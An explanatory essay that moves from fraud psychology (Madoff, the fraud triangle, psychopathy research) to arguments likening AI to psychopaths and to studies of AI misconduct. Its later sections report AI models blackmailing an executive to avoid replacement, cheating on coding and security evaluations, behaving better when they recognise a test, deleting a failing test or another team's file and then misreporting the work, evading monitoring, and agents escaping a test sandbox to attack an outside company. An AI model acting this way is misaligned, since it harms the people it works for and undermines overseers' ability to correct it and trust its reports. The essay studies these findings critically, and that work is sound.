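An independent bank usually holds a fund's shares and can confirm that they exist. Madoff's firm claimed to hold the shares itself, and its auditor was a practice with one active accountant. Some professional investors noticed this and stayed away. Others ran "feeder funds", which earned large fees for collecting money for Madoff, and they had little reason to look closely.

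Harry Markopolos, an analyst at another investment firm, tried to reproduce Madoff's results and found that the strategy could not have produced them. There were not enough options on the market for the amounts Madoff claimed to manage. Markopolos first warned the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, in 2000, and sent a much longer warning in 2005.

In 2006 Madoff gave the regulator's investigators his account number at the central depository, which keeps records of who holds which shares. He expected them to call the depository and discover his fraud within days, but they never asked for the records. The regulator's inspector general later found that, early in 2005, one feeder fund's statements showed about $2.5 billion in large-company shares, while the depository's records showed less than $20 million for Madoff's whole firm. The investigators had caught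 Madoff in contradictions but accepted his explanations.

Madoff's fraud ended in December 2008 because he ran out of cash. During the financial crisis, clients asked to withdraw about $7 billion, far more than the bank account held. Madoff confessed to his sons, who reported him. By then, clients' account statements showed a total of nearly $65 billion.

These events don't show what Madoff felt. When he pleaded guilty in 2009, he said that he was ashamed and that he had expected the scheme to end soon after it began. He might have felt guilty for years, or he might have felt no guilt and said this to impress the judge. In either case, a call to the depository would have exposed the fraud.

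### Opportunity, pressure and excuses

In the early 1950s, the American criminologist Donald Cressey interviewed men imprisoned for embezzlement. He concluded that a trusted person steals when he has a money problem he can't tell anyone about, sees that he could secretly solve it by abusing his position, and finds a way to justify the theft so that he can still see himself as honest. Later writers named these conditions pressure, opportunity and rationalisation, and called the three together the "fraud triangle". Wang and colleagues describe a newer version that adds capability, which includes confidence and skill at lying.

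Suppose a bookkeeper has gambling debts, and nobody else checks the company's accounts. She takes $500 and tells herself it is a loan, because stealing would trouble her. When she can't repay the money, she has to take more to hide the gap. On this view, many fraudsters feel guilt and use excuses to overcome it, whereas someone who felt no guilt would not need an excuse.

In the example of the two traders, a trader without guilt needed a 1/2 chance of further trade to stay honest. Guilt that took 1 point off his payoff from cheating lowered that threshold to 1/3. If an excuse halved this loss, the threshold would rise to 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43. A good enough excuse could therefore make a person with normal guilt behave almost like someone without any.

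Some fraudsters describe great distress. Walter Pavlo, who stole millions of dollars while working for the telephone company MCI, later said that he felt no happiness at the time, and he began to sedate himself with alcohol and antidepressants. But fear of arrest could cause the same distress as guilt, and a convicted fraudster has good reason to say he feels remorse.

Questionnaires give mixed support to the theory. *Cognitive rationalization in occupational fraud* describes a scale of the excuses fraudsters use, built from interviews, earlier scales and official penalty notices. But in the Spanish study, economic offenders agreed less than other prisoners with general excuses for wrongdoing. Among all the prisoners, those who agreed more also tended to score higher on psychopathy (r = .36). If excuses served only to quiet guilt, callous people should have less use for them. Perhaps agreeing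 with such statements often just shows that someone doesn't care, while a fraudster with a conscience relies on an excuse that fits his own case, such as the bookkeeper's loan.

Other theories emphasise the people around the offender. Kaspar (2013) lists several that criminologists have applied to corporate crime, including Edwin Sutherland's theory of differential association, which holds that people learn the methods of crime and its justifications from their associates. A new salesman whose colleagues all inflate their figures may come to regard this as part of the job. Since Sutherland, many criminologists have assumed that personality hardly matters in such crimes. Alalehto (2003), in *Economic Crime*, disputed this after interviewing 128 Swedish businessmen about people they knew. They often described the offenders as manipulative, disagreeable or anxious, though knowing about the offences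 may have biased their memories.

Opportunity and group norms can't be the whole explanation. In the first coin-toss experiment, everyone had the same opportunity to cheat for the same bonus, and 87% did not. *Cheat, cheat, repeat* (Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues, 2024) also found that people who cheat in one task tend to cheat in similar ones. That is a reason to take a record of small dishonesty seriously, but it doesn't show that someone who cheats in a coin toss would steal from a pension fund.

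Even so, psychopathy could explain only a small share of fraud, because it is rare. If 1% of employees were highly psychopathic and each was five times as likely as the others to steal, they would make up only about 5% of the thieves. A company that wants less fraud should therefore first reduce the opportunity, for example by having one person approve payments and another check the bank statement. This works whether or not a bookkeeper would feel guilty about stealing, so the company doesn't need to find out.

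### Fraudsters nobody caught

Convicted fraudsters are a poor guide to how common psychopathy is among fraudsters in general. Suppose 10% of all fraudsters are highly psychopathic. If they were twice as likely as other fraudsters to go to prison, they would make up about 18% of imprisoned fraudsters, and if they were half as likely, only about 5%. Either could be true. As with violence, careful and callous offenders may be harder to catch than impulsive ones, and charming fraudsters may also persuade their employers not to call the police.

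Undetected fraud can also distort the comparison groups. Some of the working managers in Blickle's study may have been stealing from their companies when they filled in the questionnaire, which would make the two groups look more alike than honest and dishonest managers are. Companies sometimes dismiss an embezzler quietly to avoid bad publicity, and he can then apply for his next job with a clean record.

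The cheating experiments largely avoid this problem, but the stakes were tiny and the victims were researchers whom the workers would never meet. A manager who robs his company's pension fund may see his victims every day. The experiments can't show whether seeing them would stop him or he would find an excuse.

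## Arguments that AI resembles a psychopath

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to continue text and can write a moving apology, but there is no good evidence that it feels anything. Many writers think AI is a simpler case than a convicted fraudster, whose feelings of guilt nobody can observe directly. Some of these writers therefore compare AI to a psychopath or, using the word loosely, a sociopath. They draw different conclusions from the comparison about legal responsibility, the design of caring robots and the dangers of future AI. Each argument depends partly on claims about people that researchers have tested.

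### Responsibility without moral emotions

Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, discusses AI agents, meaning systems that choose actions to achieve a goal someone has set. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. "Successful" psychopaths, who are callous and manipulative but not especially impulsive, lack moral emotions.
2. AI agents lack moral emotions too.
3. Both can still work out how to achieve their goals.
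4. So anyone who thinks responsibility requires moral emotions should excuse both, and anyone who holds such psychopaths responsible can't excuse AI agents merely because they lack those emotions.

Courts generally hold psychopathic defendants responsible because these defendants aren't delusional and can choose whether to break the law. Some philosophers object that it is unfair to blame someone who can't grasp why hurting people matters. Others reply that a person who knows an act will injure someone, and sees this as no reason to stop, has exactly the attitude that people blame. Nerantzi doesn't choose between these views, but asks their supporters to apply them consistently. An AI agent might still escape responsibility for other reasons, such as being unable to suffer.

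The first premise, about psychopaths themselves, is the weakest. Nerantzi relies partly on Blair's study of moral and conventional rules, whose findings were only weakly supported by later research on prisoners. The evidence fits psychopaths having a weak conscience better than having none. If Larsen is right that the construct of psychopathy has not held up when tested, the premise is weaker still.

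A judge could hold a psychopathic man responsible because he has some capacity for guilt and ignored it, yet excuse a machine that has none. Nerantzi acknowledges that psychopathic people and AI agents lack typical moral emotions for different reasons, since psychopathic people are conscious and have an impairment, whereas AI agents probably have no feelings to impair. Nerantzi also cites a study linking callousness to a higher tolerance for pain, which might make them more alike, although people who tolerate pain well still feel it.

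### Vulnerability as a remedy

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing antisocial robots*, use the comparison to recommend a different way of building machines. In outline, they argue:

1. Current work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise emotions and respond suitably, but not to share them.
2. Understanding feelings without sharing them promotes sociopathic behaviour.
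3. To share another's distress, a machine needs something like vulnerability to harm.
4. So preventing sociopathic robots requires machines that are vulnerable and fully empathic.

Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* describes a proposal by the neurologist Antonio Damasio to have a machine treat some of its internal variables as its health and try to keep them in balance. Harmful actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it.

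Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested part of this idea in simulations. One agent had food and could either eat it or pass it to a partner who had none. The agents learned by trial and error, and earned a reward whenever their "drive", a measure of unmet need, fell. For some agents, the partner's need counted too:

total drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

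If hunger counts as a drive of 1, feeding a hungry partner lowers the total drive of an agent with this coupling by 0.5, but doesn't change that of an agent without it. Agents that could see the partner's hunger but lacked the coupling hardly ever shared food. Agents with the coupling did share, and those that could also see the partner's hunger did so mainly when the partner needed food.

This supports the claim that recognising a need doesn't by itself produce help. But the agents that didn't share could also starve, so the coupling, rather than vulnerability, explains the sharing. A programmer can reward a machine for someone else's welfare without giving it a body or anything like one.

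Evidence from humans supports the same conclusion. Psychopathic people can feel pain and will die, but this doesn't make them compassionate. They also don't fit the second premise neatly, because they are slightly worse than others at working out what people think and feel. Better conduct also doesn't always require more empathy. In the trial by Kimonis and Fleming, most of the callous children who completed treatment behaved better, but few gained much empathy.

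In a later paper, *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues give another reason to expect vulnerable machines to care about others. A machine that can break down permanently does best by keeping many options open. Other agents can give it more options by sharing resources or information, so it has a reason to look after them. It may even come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

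Much of this sounds more like incentive than compassion. A care-home robot that helps people because they are useful to it would have little reason to comfort a dying man. Yoshida and Man also simulated two agents moving around a field. Either could become too weak to move and need the other to bring food, but agents without the coupling still didn't learn to help. The simulation was very simple, and its agents may have failed to learn that helping would benefit them, but the result gives some reason to doubt that mutual dependence is enough.

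Vulnerability could also make a machine more dangerous. A robot with a drive to preserve itself has a reason to resist when its owner tries to switch it off. Crable similarly argues that threatening AI with shutdown could simply encourage it to avoid detection.

*Computer says "No"* (2022) points out that human empathy is biased, and that people can use their understanding of others' feelings to hurt them. It considers an alternative, rational compassion, which would mean helping people without imitating human empathy. A robot nurse that responded most to visible distress might neglect a quiet patient who was more seriously ill.

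### Ruthlessness by default

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, makes a claim about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. Today's language models are not its target. The argument has five steps:

1. An AI that achieves impressive things must have some way to find actions that work. In practice, it either searches for actions that bring about a desired outcome or imitates skilled people.
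2. Searching for outcomes is ruthless by default, because it favours whatever works best.
3. Imitating people is not, because most people aren't ruthless.
4. Only the search for outcomes can take AI far beyond what people already know.
5. So superintelligence will be ruthless unless someone discovers how to prevent it.

A programmer might try to teach an AI that lying is bad by penalising the lies she catches. According to Byrnes, a system that searches for the best outcome would in effect learn that getting caught lying is bad. Similarly, a system with the goal of making someone happy could end up drugging him. Byrnes points out that systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards results, often find loopholes that earn the reward without doing what the programmers intended.

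The fourth step is harder to defend. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and doubts that they would develop new sciences as humanity has. They would need some way to select the ideas that work, and Byrnes thinks this selection would gradually replace what they had learned from people. A commenter replied that humans in the same virtual world could make such progress by pursuing goals while their social instincts restrained them. A good enough imitation of humans might then acquire both the ability and the restraint.

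The commenter also noted that developers now train language models with more and more reinforcement learning. Byrnes maintains that the models' abilities still come almost entirely from imitation. If that stops being true, a model could combine habits learned from people with a strong search for ways to get results, and the argument doesn't establish which would have more influence on its behavior.

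Byrnes attributes human decency to evolved social instincts. Psychopathy offers a rough test of this, because people with weaker social instincts should behave more ruthlessly. They do, but only somewhat. In Jones and Paulhus's coin-toss experiment, anyone who cared only about the bonus had every reason to cheat, but most people who scored high on psychopathy didn't.

This can't refute Byrnes, because callous people don't completely lack moral emotions. A callous person may still feel some guilt, and also has an upbringing, habits and a reputation. An AI built only to achieve results might have nothing comparable.

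Psychopathic people also tend to be impulsive, whereas the AI Byrnes describes would plan carefully. In the example of the two traders, impatience made a trader without guilt harder to keep honest. A patient AI could therefore be easier to keep honest than a psychopathic person as long as its owners can detect cheating and respond, but it would also be much better at waiting to cheat until they can't.

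### Motives and punishment

Nerantzi describes AI agents and psychopaths as calculators of their own interest. A swindler usually wants money to spend, but a program that manages a pension fund has no use for the money, so assuming that it is greedy would project a human motive onto it. A chatbot may write about greed or a fear of death because people do, and researchers can prompt it to imitate psychopathic traits, but neither shows what guides its behaviour at other times.

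An AI system can cause harm without greed. Nerantzi gives the examples of an AI agent that blackmails its opponent to win at chess and another that manipulates markets to maximise profit. An employer who suspects a psychopathic accountant would look for what he stands to gain, but with an AI accountant she should ask what goal its developers trained it to pursue, what instructions it has and who profits if it cheats.

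Crable notes that human sociopaths at least fear consequences for themselves, while an AI has no pain or death to fear. Psychopathic people may respond less than others to the threat of punishment, but prison still takes away things they want, whereas an AI may have nothing of its own to lose.

Nerantzi suggests that economic penalties might influence an AI agent that can't suffer. Suppose a trading program can make $1 million by manipulating a market, and the regulator catches one such scheme in five. If the program counts fines as losses, manipulation becomes unprofitable once the fine exceeds $5 million, because a one-in-five chance of a $5 million fine is an expected loss of $1 million. If the program hides its trades so well that the regulator catches only one scheme in 50, the fine has to exceed $50 million.

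This works only if fines affect the program's goal. If its developers reward it for trading profits and leave out legal costs, no fine will deter it. Fining the company would make more sense, because the company can change the program or stop using it.

### Copies and records

A person has one record for life, so if a bookkeeper steals from one employer, the next may find out and refuse to hire her. But a company can copy, retrain or replace an AI model, perhaps without changing the product's name, so customers may not know which model's record they are looking at.

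Testing a model can nevertheless give far more evidence than a job applicant's references. Researchers can put identical copies through the same temptation thousands of times. If 3,000 independent trials produced no theft, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the rate of theft would be about 1 in 1,000. But at that rate, a model given a million similar tasks a day would commit about 1,000 thefts a day. The trials may also be a poor guide to how the model behaves after retraining or under new instructions.

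Copies of a model also share its faults. If one copy approves payments and another checks the bank statement, whatever leads the first to approve a false invoice may lead the second to overlook the payment.

### Emotion representations in language models

An apology is weak evidence about how a language model will behave. *From Apology to Action* (2026) tested language models in repeated games where players lost no points for apologizing. The models sometimes expressed regret and then defected again. The study couldn't determine whether they were using apologies strategically, misdescribing their own choices or acting inconsistently.

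Other researchers have therefore studied models' internal activity, an approach called interpretability. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026) reports experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model developed by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotions, the researchers had the model write stories about characters who felt the emotion, without naming it. Then they recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories. They averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average across all of them to get a pattern, or "emotion vector", for that emotion.

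The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In a message where a user described taking a painkiller and asked for more, changing only the dose from a safe level to a dangerous one increased activity along the "terrified" vector.

The researchers then tested whether the vectors influence behaviour by adding or subtracting them while the model worked, a method they call steering. In one scenario, the model played an assistant that read a company's emails. It learned that another AI would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The table shows how often the model resorted to blackmail.

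| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Steering also changed how often the model cheated on programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly, from about 5% of the time with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. In one example of cheating, the text showed no sign of desperation, so someone who read only the model's written reasoning would have missed the influence.

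These results are evidence against seeing AI as a purely cold calculator, because the model's conduct depended on something that works, in some respects, like an emotion. The results also complicate Byrnes's contrast, because a model that learns from human writing can learn the behavior of desperate people as well as decent ones.

In one finding that looks more like psychopathy, steering the model away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model then justified its choice confidently and with few moral reservations. This resembles what the theory that fearlessness weakens conscience describes, but an artificial change in one scenario is weak evidence for the parallel.

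Warmth had drawbacks too. When a user claimed that his paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely disagreed, but the model steered towards "loving" encouraged his belief and called it a gift. Giving a machine more of something like affection could therefore make it less honest, which challenges the expectation that artificial empathy will make machines trustworthy.

The 171 emotions include guilt, remorse and compassion, but the steering effects that Sofroniew and colleagues describe in detail mostly involve other emotions, so the results don't establish that anything like guilt restrains the model. The researchers also had to use an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 for the blackmail tests, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. Like a prisoner's good behaviour at a parole hearing, a clean test record may be misleading, because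 a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated part of the work using Google's Gemma 2 27B before any training as an assistant. As in Claude, the emotion vectors differed mainly in how pleasant the emotion is. The correlation with human ratings of pleasantness was .72, compared with .81 for Claude. The second main difference in Claude, between intense and mild emotions, appeared less reliably in Gemma. Much of the pattern was already present in Gemma's representations of single words, before it had processed any context. An orderly map of emotions is therefore weak evidence of anything like an emotional state. Steering experiments are more informative, but Hollowell didn't repeat them.

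None of this shows whether a model feels anything. Claude used the same emotion vectors for the user, the assistant and fictional characters, much as a novelist can work out what an angry character would do without being angry. The vectors also mostly followed the emotion relevant to the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting state like that of a grieving person, who stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. But they point out that their methods could have missed such a state, and that a model may not need one because it can look back at earlier parts of a conversation.

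Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that the vectors influence behaviour but considers this only part of what emotions do. Fear changes what a person notices, remembers and is ready to do, and researchers have not shown such coordinated effects in a model. Zare also argues that a stable emotional character requires a body with something at stake, a continuous history and a sense of self. This is a philosophical proposal, and a different kind of system might develop a stable emotional character in other ways.

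Developers can use these findings without settling whether models have feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring for strong activity along vectors such as "desperate" and checking the model's work more closely when it appears. They also warn against simply penalising displays of negative emotion, because a model might learn to hide the signs while the underlying activity still affected its behaviour.

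## Experiments on psychopathic traits in language models

Sofroniew and colleagues studied emotion patterns that a language model had already learned. Other researchers have given models psychopathic traits, then tested them with questionnaires and games designed for people. The altered models gave more callous answers, but such answers are weak evidence of how a model will behave on a job. Records of how often models cheat are better evidence, although the same model may cheat much more in one setting than in another.

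### Training models on personality questionnaires

*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) begins with an online survey in which 318 people answered questionnaires on empathy and the Dark Triad (psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism). Of these, 277 also completed moral dilemmas, gambling tasks and games in which they could gain by lying.

The researchers then gave seven language models a little further training towards one or more of these traits, using answers to personality questionnaires, in some cases only a few dozen. They tested each altered model five times on a different Dark Triad questionnaire and on some of the tests that people had taken. The table shows the average results for the models trained towards psychopathy.

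| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated psychopathy (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.58 |
| Self-rated cognitive empathy (1 to 5) | 3.62 | 3.84 |
| Absence of pleasure in others' suffering (1 to 5) | 4.64 | 2.89 |
| Harmful choices when the benefit was small | 22% | 50% |
| Harmful choices when the benefit was large | 50% | 71% |
| Selfish lies (out of 3) | 1.03 | 1.53 |

Lulla and colleagues conclude that the changes "closely mirrored human antisocial profiles". The two match well on empathy. People who scored high on psychopathy also reported less sympathy and more pleasure in others' suffering, and the ability to read emotions did not help predict psychopathy scores.

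The match is less convincing for behaviour. Once the researchers had taken empathy, age and sex into account, none of the dilemmas, games or gambling tasks helped predict a person's psychopathy score. The models trained towards psychopathy, by contrast, lied more and chose harm more often. Lying did help predict narcissism in people, but the overall prediction was less accurate than guessing the average score for everyone.

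Some of the altered models may also have been answering less sensibly. A model that answered at random would, on average, choose harm in 50% of the dilemmas and tell 1.5 of the three lies. The psychopathy-trained models did almost exactly that in the lying game and in the dilemmas where the benefit was small. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the training made the models worse at following instructions. But random answers can't explain why harmful choices rose from 50% to 71% when the benefit was large, or why self-rated psychopathy rose well past the midpoint of the scale.

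The training was not very specific either. The models trained towards psychopathy scored even higher on Machiavellianism (3.96), as did the models trained towards narcissism. They may have learned to answer questions like a generic villain rather than to show the particular mixture of traits that psychologists call psychopathy.

### Strengthening callousness inside one model

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) changed the answers of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B without retraining it. They looked for features (recognisable patterns of internal activity) that distinguished manipulative answers from kind ones. They then strengthened three of these features while the model answered questions, much as Sofroniew and colleagues had steered Claude.

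The altered model scored 3.73 for callousness on a five-point scale, up from 1.77, while its cognitive empathy score fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. Its average score on 12 questions about situations such as taking credit for a team's work rose from 1.38 to 2.15. The darkest possible score was 5, so it still leaned towards decent choices.

Berg and Lulla report an effect size of 10.62 for that change, much larger than the *d* of about 0.6 that links Factor 2 to reoffending. But that *d* is relative to how much individuals vary, whereas they ran one model five times in each condition, and its scores varied by only about 0.07 points between runs. Dividing a rise of 0.77 points by 0.07 gives an effect above 10. If the scores had come from different people and varied by 0.7 points, the same rise would give an effect of 1.1.

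The same calculation undermines the claim that cognitive empathy stayed "intact". Cognitive empathy fell by 0.42 points, which is also an effect size of about 10 because those scores hardly varied either. Comparing the changes in points is more informative, and by that measure callousness did change far more than cognitive empathy.

Weakening the three features raised the model's callousness score slightly, to 2.10, and led it to choose harm in about twice as many moral dilemmas as the unaltered model. If callousness simply increased with the strength of these features, weakening them should have had the opposite effect.

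Berg and Lulla also found no change in deception, and suggest that safety training may have protected the model's honesty better than its kindness. Their main evidence is a game in which the model could mislead another player about which option paid more. But the model gave the same answers as a normal assistant even when the researchers told it to act as a deeply Machiavellian person, so the game is unlikely to detect subtler changes.

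Two of the 12 situational questions provide slightly better evidence. The altered model still refused to let a colleague take the blame for its mistake or to hide a car's defect from a buyer. Both questions could have revealed a change, because the model playing the manipulator averaged 4.83 out of 5 across all 12, which required darker answers to both. But the altered model became more willing to claim credit for other people's work and to let a useful misunderstanding continue. Berg and Lulla counted these as grandiosity and exploitation, but many people would call them dishonest. In the earlier study by Lulla and colleagues, which tested seven models including the same Llama model, lying increased after training.

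### What a questionnaire can show about a model

Psychologists wrote these questionnaires for people, who can compare a statement with their memories and feelings. A man who agrees that he enjoys seeing others suffer may be lying, but he has experiences that could make the statement true. Nobody knows whether a language model has anything comparable, and its answer may reflect only what people with a certain character tend to write.

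A good mimic would also score high on cognitive empathy. When Berg and Lulla told the model to play a Machiavellian person, its callousness score reached the maximum of 5, and its cognitive empathy score rose to 4.27. A short description of a character was enough to produce the cold but perceptive profile that many people associate with psychopathy. Real people with high psychopathy scores fit that profile less neatly, because they tend to be slightly worse at reading others. The model may have reproduced the popular image of a psychopath that it learned from human writing.

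Berg and Lulla's comparison shows that a model's description of itself can change while its choices stay the same. When they strengthened features selected by their labels, such as "narcissistic", the model's self-rated Dark Triad traits rose from 2.56 to 2.96, but its answers to the 12 situational questions did not measurably change. The features they found by comparing manipulative with kind answers changed both the self-ratings and the choices. This is a good reason to prefer tests of what a model chooses, although the choices here were hypothetical.

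It is also unclear how far the findings apply to current models. Berg and Lulla studied one model from 2024, and the seven models in the other study are well behind those now in use. Companies have since changed how they train models, so features that make one model callous may have no equivalent in another.

### How often models cheat

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by giving a model a task and recording whether it cheats. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests 20 models as agents in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

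The table gives some of the results that Gray Swan published in December 2026.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures are not precise enough to rank models with similar rates, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train models on them. It pays for the public tests itself, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in good relations with them.

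If none of these models feels guilt, a lack of guilt can't explain why some cheat much more than others. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones in its cybersecurity tests. It attributes much of the variation to how developers trained the models.

Every model that the UK's AI Security Institute tested sometimes tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. When a setup error made a task impossible, one model ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's testing system.

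AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or against the rules. They did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, so a denial wasn't necessarily a lie. But anyone who relied on the models' own accounts would have missed much of the cheating. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention it either.

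### Whether a good record carries over to new settings

An employer checks a bookkeeper's record because people who were honest in one job are more likely to be honest in the next. A language model's honesty can change greatly with small changes in its instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean failure. People also responded to a warning in Jones and Paulhus's coin-toss experiment, but less strongly. Four models cheated more after stricter instructions, but chance may explain some of those increases because each model attempted each task only once per set of instructions.

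Other agents can have an even larger effect. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six models in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate cheat and have the work accepted. On a new problem, with no record of anyone else's work to copy, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat did so again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A company that tests an agent alone could therefore badly underestimate how often it will cheat in a team.

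Cheating on a test can also harm people outside it. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) avoids an artificial setting by examining 8,600 real sessions in which agents helped people write software. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of the sessions, or about 170, and seriously evaded monitoring at a similar rate. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to update, then said that it had converted the tests.

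Developers hope to solve the problem by giving models a character that holds up in situations nobody foresaw. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values the company wants its models to have, but warns that their behaviour might not always match those values. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such training carries over to new situations, using older Claude models and fictional dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown. Training a model on very similar dilemmas improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people about their own ethical problems cut its misconduct on the test to about zero, even though the test put the model itself in the dilemma.

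This is good evidence that a model can learn something broader than the right answer to a particular test. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's own account of the research, reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time, whereas no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this evaluation. But later models may recognise the scenario as a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did, so their perfect scores are weaker evidence than they would otherwise be.

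Faisal describes Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misconduct.

Most safety data comes from developers, according to Faisal. Independent tests such as Gray Swan's can therefore help show whether a model behaves as well as its developer reports.
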